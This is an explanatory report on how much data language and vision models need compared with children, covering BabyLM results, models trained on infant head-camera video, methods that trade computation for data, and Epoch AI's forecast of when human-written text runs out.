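| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Both | Each layer of the network draws on all the layers before it |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | Both | One network learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one |
| 2025 | Simple Diffusion | 100 million words, language tasks | The model restores text with varying amounts hidden |
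| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10 million words, language tasks | Training hides the words the model finds hardest |
| 2025 | CLASS-IT | 100 million words, human-likeness | Extra training on following instructions |
| 2025 | MoEP | 10 million words, human-likeness | The network contains several specialised parts |
| 2025 | BLM | Interaction with a larger model | A larger model scores the small one's stories, and RL does the rest |

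Progress has not been steady. In 2025 the organisers retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, under the new ten-pass limit as a baseline. With 100 million words, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. With 10 million words, the winning entry beat it by 58.3 to 57.3. Only four teams entered the 100-million-word track that year, so this is weak evidence of how much room for improvement is left.

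The most popular idea in the competition has been curriculum learning, which means ordering the training text from easy to hard. It has mostly failed. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes attempts to rank text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, none of which helped consistently. Methods that use the model's own predictions to choose what it practises have had more effect, and a related method, AMLM-Hard-Decay, has been successful. Ranking text in advance may fail because a sentence that linguists call simple isn't necessarily one the model is ready to learn from. Curriculum learning may also differ from what children experience, if Frank is right that parents don't grade their speech to the child's level.

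### No robust in-context learning

The BabyLM result most relevant to self-improvement concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a prompt. Some of the competition's tests involve extra training on each task, which is slow. In 2025 the organisers looked into using prompts instead to save computing time, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that the training data were too limited for robust in-context learning to emerge.

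Charpentier and colleagues suggest a reason, drawing on 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues. In-context learning seems to depend on parts of the network called induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current token in the prompt and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. In the 2022 work, induction heads formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An entrant's model trained on 100 million words ten times over has processed a billion words, still well short of that. The figure comes from particular models and training settings, so it isn't a minimum for every method. Charpentier and colleagues consider it an open research problem to get such mechanisms to form with much less data.

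### An AI researcher enters the 2026 round

The fourth round of BabyLM added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. On 8 September 2026, the top two places in the public ranking of models trained on 10 million words went to models developed by Qiushi Engine, an AI research system from Zhejiang University. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system read the literature, designed methods, and ran and analysed the experiments.

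The system trained its first strong model partly on shortened restatements of the training text, which freed up some of the word allowance for other material. It then tested what makes a model use information from earlier in a passage. A model can often predict a word well from nearby words alone. For the next version, the system hid more of these nearby words, while training the model to keep its existing predictions on ordinary text.

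That version averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 42.02 for its predecessor and 41.80 for the best model from anyone else. The margins are small, and neighbouring entries in the ranking sometimes differed by only 0.01. Another entry scored slightly higher on the seven language tasks but lower on the two measures of similarity to human behaviour.

Yang and colleagues call their process "Research RSI," for recursive self-improvement of the research process, because findings from one stage shaped the next. It differs from the loop that forecasters of fast progress have in mind because the improved model did not make Qiushi Engine better. A model trained on 10 million words cannot do research. The example matters more as evidence that an AI system can already do competitive research on sample efficiency, at least where experiments are small and the score is clear.

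### How far the models get with grammar

Grammar should be a good subject for this comparison, because nearly all children master it without needing texts such as encyclopedias. The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each containing a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score about 90%, and their pooled judgements score 96%.

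Bazin and colleagues reviewed models from the first three BabyLM rounds and several related studies. They found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any test of syntax. The best model on BLiMP, one of these tests, was GPT-BERT, which scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. By the age of five, when they have heard around 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

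The models did worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, even though "is" comes earlier in the sentence. Small models trained on conversations with children failed to follow this rule. GPT-2 models hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever text they were trained on, and increasing that text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

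Using text that resembled what children hear also made little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models and children learn in different ways, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what children hear. Researchers agree less on whether child-directed speech matters much for children themselves.

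GPT-BERT's scores probably overstate what a model can learn from only as many words as a child hears. It won when entrants could still train on their data any number of times, and more passes gave better results that year. Under the ten-pass limit, ten leading models in the September 2026 ranking for 10 million words scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. With 100 million words, the best English score in a May snapshot was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Changes to the test software may explain part of the drop, but the extra computation from more passes evidently made up for some of the missing data.

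These models fall short of people, but Charpentier and colleagues report that some from 2025 roughly matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of grammar, though not on broader tests of language understanding. So a frontier model can't need most of its trillions of training tokens to learn basic grammar. This supports the suspicion that models need more data than people partly because they learn about a wider range of things.

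### One family's speech

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on what particular children heard, rather than on a mix of stories and subtitles. Their transcripts came from BabyView, a set of videos from cameras that young children wore at home. They trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and another on all the transcripts together. They tried GPT-2 and GPT-BERT in two sizes each.

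The single-family GPT-2 models averaged 55% on Zorro, a grammar test similar to BLiMP but with simpler words. The model trained on all 20 families reached 67%. Scores for word meaning rose more slowly as the amount of data increased. Every model scored close to chance on basic knowledge of the world, such as which of two events is plausible in a given situation. Beyond the amount of speech, the variety of a family's language and the way parents and children took part in the conversation helped predict how well a model trained on its transcripts would perform.

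These models received far less input than the children did. The transcripts for an average family contain about 142,000 tokens, or roughly eight days of speech at the rate Frank measured. The largest set has about 725,000, or less than six weeks, and the transcripts for all 20 families total about five months. Like these models, a baby who has heard five months of speech cannot judge grammar. The models also received only the words, without the pictures, tone of voice or gestures that came with them.

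In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted speech from that home better than speech from the others. About 95% of the advantage came from words missing from a model's training text, which can include names and household terms. A simple program that counts short sequences of words showed nearly the same pattern of which homes resembled each other, so much of what the neural network learns at this scale may be local word statistics. Mixing text from more children improved the network's predictions for children in general but did not clearly improve its grammar.

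### Learning to learn, and what it costs

Pretraining on as many words as a child hears, at least in its standard form, does not seem to produce a model that learns faster as it goes. Frank's GPT-2 models showed constant returns, and the BabyLM models did not develop robust in-context learning, the closest thing language models have to a child's ability to use old knowledge to learn something new.

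Frontier models do have this ability, and the best of them can learn a small puzzle game from less experience than a person needs. So the experiments on child-sized data mainly show how much data standard pretraining needs to produce a fast learner. Since a company pretrains a model once and can then copy it, the finding matters more for how long it takes to automate AI research than for how fast the automated researchers could work afterwards.

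Some evidence suggests that this kind of fast learning has a limited reach. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens, far more text than induction heads seem to require, covering only what American children study up to the age of about eleven. Making the models larger, training them further with RL and giving them examples in context all improved their performance on material from the curriculum, but none of these meaningfully improved performance on material beyond it. A child who finishes fifth grade, by contrast, goes on to learn sixth-grade material. The largest model had only 5 billion parameters, so frontier models may well behave differently. If they don't, automated researchers may be slow to master the new methods they invent.

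The automated researchers could also try to fix the problem. Frank mentions meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small learning problems, as a possible way to teach rapid word learning without relying on ordinary pretraining. Ideas like this are cheap to test with 10 million words. The text already exists, a university can afford the training runs, and an AI system, Qiushi Engine, has already carried out the whole process. A shortage of data would not hold up this search. But a method that works best with 10 million words might add nothing with 10 trillion, and finding out takes much larger and more expensive experiments.

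## A vision model trained on video from children's head cameras

Vision offers a cleaner test of whether a better learning method can replace data, because researchers have recordings of roughly what young children see. They can keep the video fixed and change only how the model learns from it. SAYCam, the older of the two main collections, has about 475 hours of video from three children, who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 2025 release of BabyView, the source of the transcripts for the single-family language models, has 868 hours from 34 children.

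In April 2026 a Stanford group that includes Frank reported a method that learns far more from this video than earlier methods did, as measured by several tests of perception. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned from about three months' worth of a child's waking hours and did about as well as some systems trained on labelled examples.

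### What earlier models learned from infant video

In 2024, researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, paired with transcripts of what people said to him. When they gave it a word such as "ball" and four images, it chose the right image 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from across the web, scored only 66.7%, partly because some of the images are ambiguous.

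*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the work with all three children, using transcripts made by speech-recognition software. On a harder test with 41 kinds of object and place, the best models for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. More video of the child used for the 2024 model added little. Training on 3.5 times as much data raised accuracy on the original test only to 63.2%.

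The 2024 model also went through its shuffled data up to 400 times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same kind on the video once, in the order the child lived it. Its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 57.3% for the shuffled and repeated version. Their method, which stores some past footage and replays it, reached 43.4%. So the early success depended heavily on repetition that no child gets.

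Models that learned from the images alone had similar results. Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, and the best reached about 70% of the performance of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) found that models trained on its recordings did worse than models trained on curated data, especially in vision, and described closing this gap as an open challenge for the field.

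### Predicting a frame from a few of its patches

The Zero-shot World Model learns from unlabeled pairs of video frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The training program divides each frame into 1,024 square patches. It gives the network the whole earlier frame but only a random 10% of the patches from the later one, and the network predicts the rest. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to bring the predicted pixels closer to the real ones.

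Hiding most of the later frame makes the network separate what things look like from how they move. A hundred scattered patches can show where a cup has moved but not what it looks like, so the network has to get the cup's appearance from the earlier frame. A handful of patches carries most of the information about movement. In a test on other videos, revealing 1% of the later frame's patches cut the error in predicting the hidden ones by 65%, and revealing 10% cut it by 90%.

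The network outputs only a predicted image, so Aw and colleagues work out an object's distance and outline by changing the input slightly, running the network again and comparing the results. They call the method "zero-shot" because the network never trains on examples of the tasks.

To measure motion, the researchers add a white dot to the earlier frame and see where it appears in the model's prediction. To judge depth, they do the same with a pair of images from two side-by-side cameras, since nearer points shift more between the two views.

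Finding an object's outline combines several of these steps. Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a table:

1. The program uses the photograph as the earlier frame and hides nearly all of the later one.
2. It places a patch of the cup in the later frame, about 30 pixels from its original position. It also reveals the corners of the photograph unchanged, which signals that the camera has not moved.
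3. The network predicts the hidden patches. In its training videos the parts of an object usually moved together, so it predicts an image in which the whole cup has shifted and the table has not.
4. The program measures the motion between the photograph and the prediction, and marks the pixels that moved as the cup.
5. It repeats this for eight directions and combines the answers.

The physics test works similarly. The program shows the network where a person's hand ends up, and the network predicts what happens to the objects the hand was touching.

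### How well it does

For comparison, Aw and colleagues retrained two leading methods for learning without labels, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, on the same 868 hours. They also tested supervised systems, which learn from examples labeled with the right answers. The table shows results for the larger of their two models, which has a billion parameters.

| Test | Zero-shot World Model | DINOv3, same video | V-JEPA 2, same video | Best supervised system |
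|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames | 65.0% | 34.9% | 21.5% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 89.3% | 72.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Overlap with the correct object outline | 50.0% | 48.4% | 37.3% | 62.2% |
| Predicting the result of a hand's movement | 95% | not tested | 37% | none available |

The comparison with methods trained on the same video matters most here because it holds the data fixed. The new method has a large lead on motion and depth but nearly ties with DINOv3 on outlines, and DINOv3 moves slightly ahead, at 51.9%, when it gets sharper images. The lead on physics is harder to measure because V-JEPA 2 does not predict pixels, so the researchers had to score it differently.

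Some of the lead comes from how the researchers extract the answers. They also tested their smaller model, with 170 million parameters, using the simpler matching procedure they had applied to DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2. Its motion score fell from 61.6% to 52.6% and its depth score from 94.2% to 87.2%, both still well above the scores of those two models. Its outline score fell from 49.6% to 41.7%, below DINOv3's. The network does seem to have learned more about motion and depth from the same video, though its finer patches may also have helped, while its advantage on outlines comes from the extraction method.

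The researchers then cut the data to 132 hours from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age. That is about two weeks of waking time, although a sample spread over 21 months is more varied than two consecutive weeks would be. The model did about as well on most of the tests as it had with the full data. It also did about as well when it went through the video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within a day or less. The word-learning models had lost much of their accuracy under similar conditions.

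More data still helps. The researchers trained the same networks on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, and the larger one's motion score rose from 65.0% to 74.0% and its outline score from 50.0% to 61.0%. The larger network's outline score was hardly better than the smaller one's after training on the children's video (50.0% against 49.6%), but much better after training on the varied video (61.0% against 52.2%). A limited supply of video therefore seems to hold back larger networks more, even with the better method.

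### What the tests leave out

None of these results compares the model with a child. Aw and colleagues assume that people would score close to 100% on such everyday tasks, and use the supervised systems as a substitute for human scores. The only human score they report is 84.5% on the depth test, where people saw one image and the model saw two. That test is also small, with 103 pairs of points in its main version. The new method closes much of the gap to supervised systems, but we can't tell from these results how far it still is from children.

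The physics test is narrow. It has 100 pairs of frames, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting image. It doesn't cover object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, because the network has no memory beyond two frames. When the outcome is uncertain, the network predicts a blurry average of the possibilities, which would be a problem for predicting further ahead.

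The model also has no language. Its skills are those of early perception, which are far from the reasoning involved in choosing an experiment.

### Less success with physics and language

Four months earlier, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) had reported a more pessimistic result in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained an earlier version of V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys2, a set of paired videos in which one shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing. A model passes if it predicts the impossible video less accurately than the possible one. Their model scored 50%, the same as guessing, while people score about 96%. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on about 3,700 times as much video scored only 52%.

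Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by acting on the world, which video alone cannot capture. The Stanford model learned to predict simple pushes and falls without any record of the children's actions, so some physics can be learned without acting. But the Stanford test and IntPhys2 measure quite different things. A standard V-JEPA 2 model scored 96% on the Stanford test, about the same as the new method, while a larger model from the same family scored close to chance on IntPhys2. A high score on the Stanford test is therefore little evidence of whether a model would detect that an object had vanished.

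Models that combine vision with language have also struggled to apply what they learn from infant video elsewhere. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one from scratch on SAYCam and gave it practice on most of the tasks in a set based on a standard assessment for young children. The model counted objects better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. But it scored 41.1% on versions of the tasks rebuilt with footage from adults' head cameras, compared with at least 55% on the children's footage and 31.8% for guessing. It also did little better than chance on two tasks it had not practised.

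*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with BabyView, the collection the Stanford group used. Lin and colleagues trained two standard designs on the video and its transcripts, then tested whether the models could match words and sentences to pictures. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. A caption describes its photograph, whereas much of what people say around a child has nothing to do with what the child is looking at. Children still learn language from this kind of input. Lin and colleagues have set up a public competition on the problem, in which entrants can change the learning method but not the data.

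### What it took to find the method

The Stanford result is good evidence that some of the data gap in perception comes from the learning method. Trained on the same video, a model with a different training task and a different way of extracting answers scored about twice as high on motion as the better of the two rival methods. Human researchers made this advance less than two years after *The BabyView dataset* posed the challenge.

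Aw and colleagues also used mostly familiar methods. An earlier model, SiamMAE, was trained in much the same way, and they regard their way of extracting answers as the main new contribution. This fits Knoche's expectation that the gap will close through better combinations of known ideas. The experiments were fairly small. Training the smaller network took about 11 hours on 32 specialised chips, so automated researchers could try a great many variations.

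But the researchers supplied some knowledge that the network did not have to learn from video. They decided which abilities to look for and wrote a procedure for each, including one that relies on the parts of an object moving together. Aw and colleagues compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain, and note that the procedures are compact enough to fit in a genome. Automated researchers looking for a similar shortcut in another field would need to know what to build in.

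They would also need a training signal as good as the one in video, where the next frame automatically provides the right answer for every prediction, but research judgement has no such signal.

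## Pretraining with a fixed amount of text and more computation

The models in the last two sections had little data to learn from, and most of them also used little computation. AI companies have plenty of computation but are running short of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at about 3% a year and the growth of pretraining computation at about fourfold a year. Companies would therefore gain a lot from using extra computation to make up for missing text. Several methods do this in small experiments, reducing the data needed by a factor of roughly five to thirteen.

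### Why rereading stops helping

The obvious thing to do with spare computation is to go through the same text again. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that later passes add less and less. They proposed a formula for the effective amount of data:

D̂ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is small, each repeat counts almost as much as new text. As R grows, the effective number of tokens approaches a ceiling of U · (1 + R*). *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) supports the finding about four passes, since the loss on text the model had not seen was still falling at the fourth pass.

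But the formula implies that extra passes never do harm, and in practice they do. A model that has gone through a text many times can predict it partly by memorising it, which doesn't help with text it hasn't seen. Its error on the training text keeps falling while its error on new text starts to rise. This is overfitting, and larger models do it sooner because they have more room to memorise. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* describes the effect by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is

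P · R · N/U

Here N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling either the repeat passes or the parameters doubles the penalty, while doubling the unique text halves it. With ordinary training methods, more computation therefore eventually stops helping. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the best way to use more computation on a fixed text is to increase the model's size and the number of passes together, until the loss stops falling and any further computation raises it.

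### 200 million tokens and no limit on computation

Kim and colleagues at Stanford looked for training methods that would keep improving models past that point. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on that much text would have only 10 million parameters.

With ordinary settings, the models overfit. Even with the number of passes over the text tuned for each model size, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. The best loss was 3.75.

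Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it back up, which favours patterns that recur in many sentences over those that appear in only one. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about thirty times the usual. Each model could then make twice as many useful passes over the text, and every increase in model size they tried improved the results. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* similarly reports that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The stronger decay also raised the loss when the models saw each text only once, so developers with plenty of text may have had no reason to use it.

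The second remedy was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues trained each model on the same text, but from a different random starting point and in a different order. The models make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out. They also cite a theory that text often contains several clues to the next word, and that each model tends to learn only some of them, with different models learning different clues. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Ensembles did better still when each model overfitted slightly, which they achieved by using twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model.

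### Estimating the best possible error

Since computation was unlimited in principle, Kim and colleagues compared methods by the loss they would reach with infinitely large models. For single models with strong weight decay, they fitted a curve to the results at four sizes:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term approaches zero, so their estimate of the best possible loss is 3.43. For ensembles, they first fitted a curve at each model size to the loss for one to five members and extended it to infinitely many members. They then fitted another curve to the resulting limits for the four model sizes and extended it to infinitely large members.

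To express a lower loss as a data saving, they worked out how much text the ordinary method would need to reach it.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated limit of the loss | Data saving at the limit | Data saving by models they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.75 (no limit; best result) | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

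The 5.17-fold saving is therefore an extrapolation. Each curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four model sizes, so it would be hard to detect if the curve had the wrong shape. When the researchers repeated the single-model runs with different random seeds, the estimated limit moved by at most 0.02, enough to change the 5.17 by about 7%. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models actually achieved a 3.75-fold saving.

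Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation with distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. Eight models with 300 million parameters each generated text, and a single new model of the same size trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the distilled model had 3.36, and the best single model trained without distillation had 3.57. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth as many parameters.

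The gains also appeared on three tests of simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by more than 9% on average, and the best distilled model beat the ordinary 300-million-parameter model by about 7%. The researchers chose their methods before looking at these tests, so they could not have tuned the methods to them.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

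In February 2026 the research company Q Labs started a public competition on the same problem. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text to train on, and the model with the lowest loss on new text wins. The main track has almost no limit on computation, with a practical maximum of a week on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

Within three weeks, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest record, a loss of 2.987. By Q Labs' reference curve, a standard model would need about 1.29 billion tokens to match that, 12.9 times as many as *q0* used. The table uses the same curve to convert earlier records.

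| Date in 2026 | Entry | Loss | Data saving | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 | 54 |
| 19 March | Larger ensemble, with each model also learning from the one before | 3.045 | 10 | about 700 |
| 23 April | More models and several changes to the network | 3.001 | 12.1 | about 2,200 |
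| June | q0 | 2.987 | 12.9 | not published |

Mandal and colleagues make an ensemble without training every member from scratch. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, and save a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. They then use a small sample of unused text to set each copy's weight in the average. This method needed about 56 passes through the text to match eight separately trained models that had made 256 passes in total. The record run made 960 passes and saved 480 copies.

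The 12.9-fold saving isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving because the two are measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a tuned model that had already gone through the text several times, while Q Labs compares entries with a simpler model that goes through its text once. When Mandal and colleagues trained their own network in the normal way, one pass gave a 2.3-fold saving on Q Labs' curve, and four passes gave a 4-fold saving. Everything after that, including 956 more passes, multiplied the saving by only about 3.2.

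The curve is also nearly flat at this level, so tiny improvements in loss look like large reductions in the text needed. On science and reasoning questions, the record model did as well as a standard one trained on 16 times as much text, but it got only 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice questions from school science tests (unrelated to ARC-AGI).

### Changing the text between passes

Another way to make rereading useful is to change the text slightly each time. Diffusion language models, such as BabyLM's Simple Diffusion, overfit much less, probably because each pass hides different parts of the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* to get the same benefit while keeping ordinary next-token prediction.

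They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Without changes to the text, its loss was lowest at the sixteenth pass, at 4.015, and then rose steadily. They tried three main changes:

- Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still asking for the original text, lowered the best loss to 3.841.
- Sometimes asking for a token up to five places ahead lowered it to 3.870.
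- Presenting half of the passages backwards lowered it to 3.910.

Combining all three changes worked best, with a loss of 3.805 at the 68th pass, but only after the researchers cut the random replacements to 5%. At 15%, the replacements damaged the context the model needed to predict further ahead, and combining random replacement with predicting further ahead hardly beat training on the unchanged text.

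It isn't clear how much this would add to the other methods. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value and far below the 0.8 that Kim and colleagues found best for a model of the same size. Stronger weight decay might have prevented much of the same overfitting.

### How much of the gap remains

The table shows the data gap that would remain if these savings applied in full to a frontier model, using three estimates of the original gap. The middle estimate corresponds to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

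| Original gap | After a 5.17-fold saving | After a 10-fold saving | After a 12.9-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 780 |
| 50,000 | 9,700 | 5,000 | 3,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 190,000 | 100,000 | 78,000 |

Even on the smallest estimate, a model would still need hundreds of times as much text as a person. Closing a gap of 10,000 would take four tenfold savings, or between five and six like the 5.17-fold saving from Kim and colleagues, and the savings would have to multiply. That is doubtful for the present methods, because weight decay, ensembling and altered text all work at least partly by reducing overfitting. We also can't multiply the 5.17-fold saving by the roughly ninefold saving that the Chinchilla law allows for unlimited model size, because the 5.17 figure already assumes infinitely large models.

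These methods also can't close the part of the gap that comes from the breadth of models' knowledge, because rereading a text can't supply facts it doesn't contain.

A fivefold saving in data could still be valuable to a company that has used up its text, since it would have the same effect as having five times as much text. For the original Chinchilla model, that would cut the error due to limited data from 0.163 to about 0.10.

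### Whether the savings survive at trillions of tokens

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and estimated a saving of more than fivefold each time. The curves they fitted of loss against data had nearly the same exponent (0.23 to 0.24) and limit (1.89 to 1.96) for each method. If the exponents and limits really are equal, the saving is the same at any amount of data. But 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times their largest dataset, and they describe the curves as noisy. Q Labs calls the behaviour of its own methods at larger scale "an open empirical question."

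Other results are mixed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simple kind of model, that the benefit of repeating data levels off after more passes when the dataset is larger, and it found the same trend in language models. The maximum benefit grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If it were exactly proportional to that logarithm, going from 200 million tokens to 10 trillion would raise it by a factor of about 1.6. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis tested repetition and paraphrasing on models with up to 600 million parameters, and found that computation becomes a poorer substitute for data as models grow and as more data is available.

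Another obstacle is the number of parameters needed for each token. Each model in Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, 10 trillion tokens would require five models with 70 trillion parameters each, fourteen times Patel's estimate for a frontier model. Current models are trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* examined 257 of them, and the typical conventional model with 10 to 100 billion parameters had trained on about 210 tokens per parameter. Larger models would need less data, but few developers could afford as many parameters per token as these experiments used.

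### What the trade costs

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary model with 600 million parameters made four passes over the text. By this estimate, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, making sixteen passes each as the ensemble recipe suggests, need about 47 times as much computation and reduce the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

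Extra computation saved less data in the Slowrun. April's record used about 350 times the computation of the first entry and roughly tripled its data saving. June's record run processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match a standard model that had processed 1.29 billion. That is about 75 times as many tokens, and the larger network added further computation.

In a software intelligence explosion, the extra computation would have to come from what the automated researchers already have. If computation already limits how fast AI can improve itself, a method that uses 75 times as much of it to save text would slow that improvement. The method makes sense only where a shortage of text limits progress more than a shortage of computation does.

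But better methods can reduce the computation needed to save data. Q Labs also runs a track that limits each run to one hour on eight chips. Between late February and late April, entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, which raises the data saving from about 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold. Run time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes, so nearly all the improvement came from better methods. The first entry cost about $12 to run, so automated researchers could afford to test thousands of ideas at this scale.

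Replacing data with computation also takes much less extra computation when the dataset is small and the model already knows a lot. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for several passes over the text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. That figure is probably too high, because smaller training batches alone raised the score on the 4 billion tokens by about four points, and the 73-billion-token run did not have that improvement. But each pass by all eight models covers only 32 billion tokens, so several passes would take only a few times as much computation as the larger run.

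Automated researchers that invent a new method would face a similar problem, because they would have a capable model but very little text about the method. Repeated passes over that text and ensembling could help without much extra computation. But even Kim and colleagues' smaller dataset had 4 billion tokens, vastly more than anyone would have written about a new method.

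## Epoch AI's forecast of when human text runs out

How much AI companies need to stretch their existing text depends on when they run out of new text. The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected companies to use up high-quality text before 2026. In a new version of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

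### How the forecast works

The forecast compares the stock of text with the amount the largest training runs use. For the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues started with the public web pages that search engines index, which hold about 510 trillion tokens. They removed text too poor to train on, then multiplied the rest by a factor of two to five, because a few passes through the same text help nearly as much as new text. That gave a stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Without the adjustment for repetition, the 300 trillion corresponds to only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text.

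To project how much text companies will use, they averaged two methods. One extends the historical growth in dataset size, which they put at 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from the computation available for training. A model needs about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and the Chinchilla rule of thumb gives it 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of C operations needs this many tokens:

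D = √(20 · C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of usable text Epoch AI expected to exist by 2028.

Training computation has stayed close to this path. Epoch AI estimates that it grows about fivefold a year, and that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is a hundredth of the 2028 figure. At this rate, the largest runs would reach that figure just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, around the middle of 2028. But companies now use much more of their computation for RL, which needs little new text, so the formula probably overstates how much text a run needs.

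### Working out a crossing date

A simpler calculation needs only the stock S, a current dataset D and a yearly growth factor g. The number of years until the dataset is as large as the stock is

log(S/D) / log(g)

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens and released it in April 2024. The stock of human text is 20 times as large. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will match the stock 3.4 years after that release, in September 2027.

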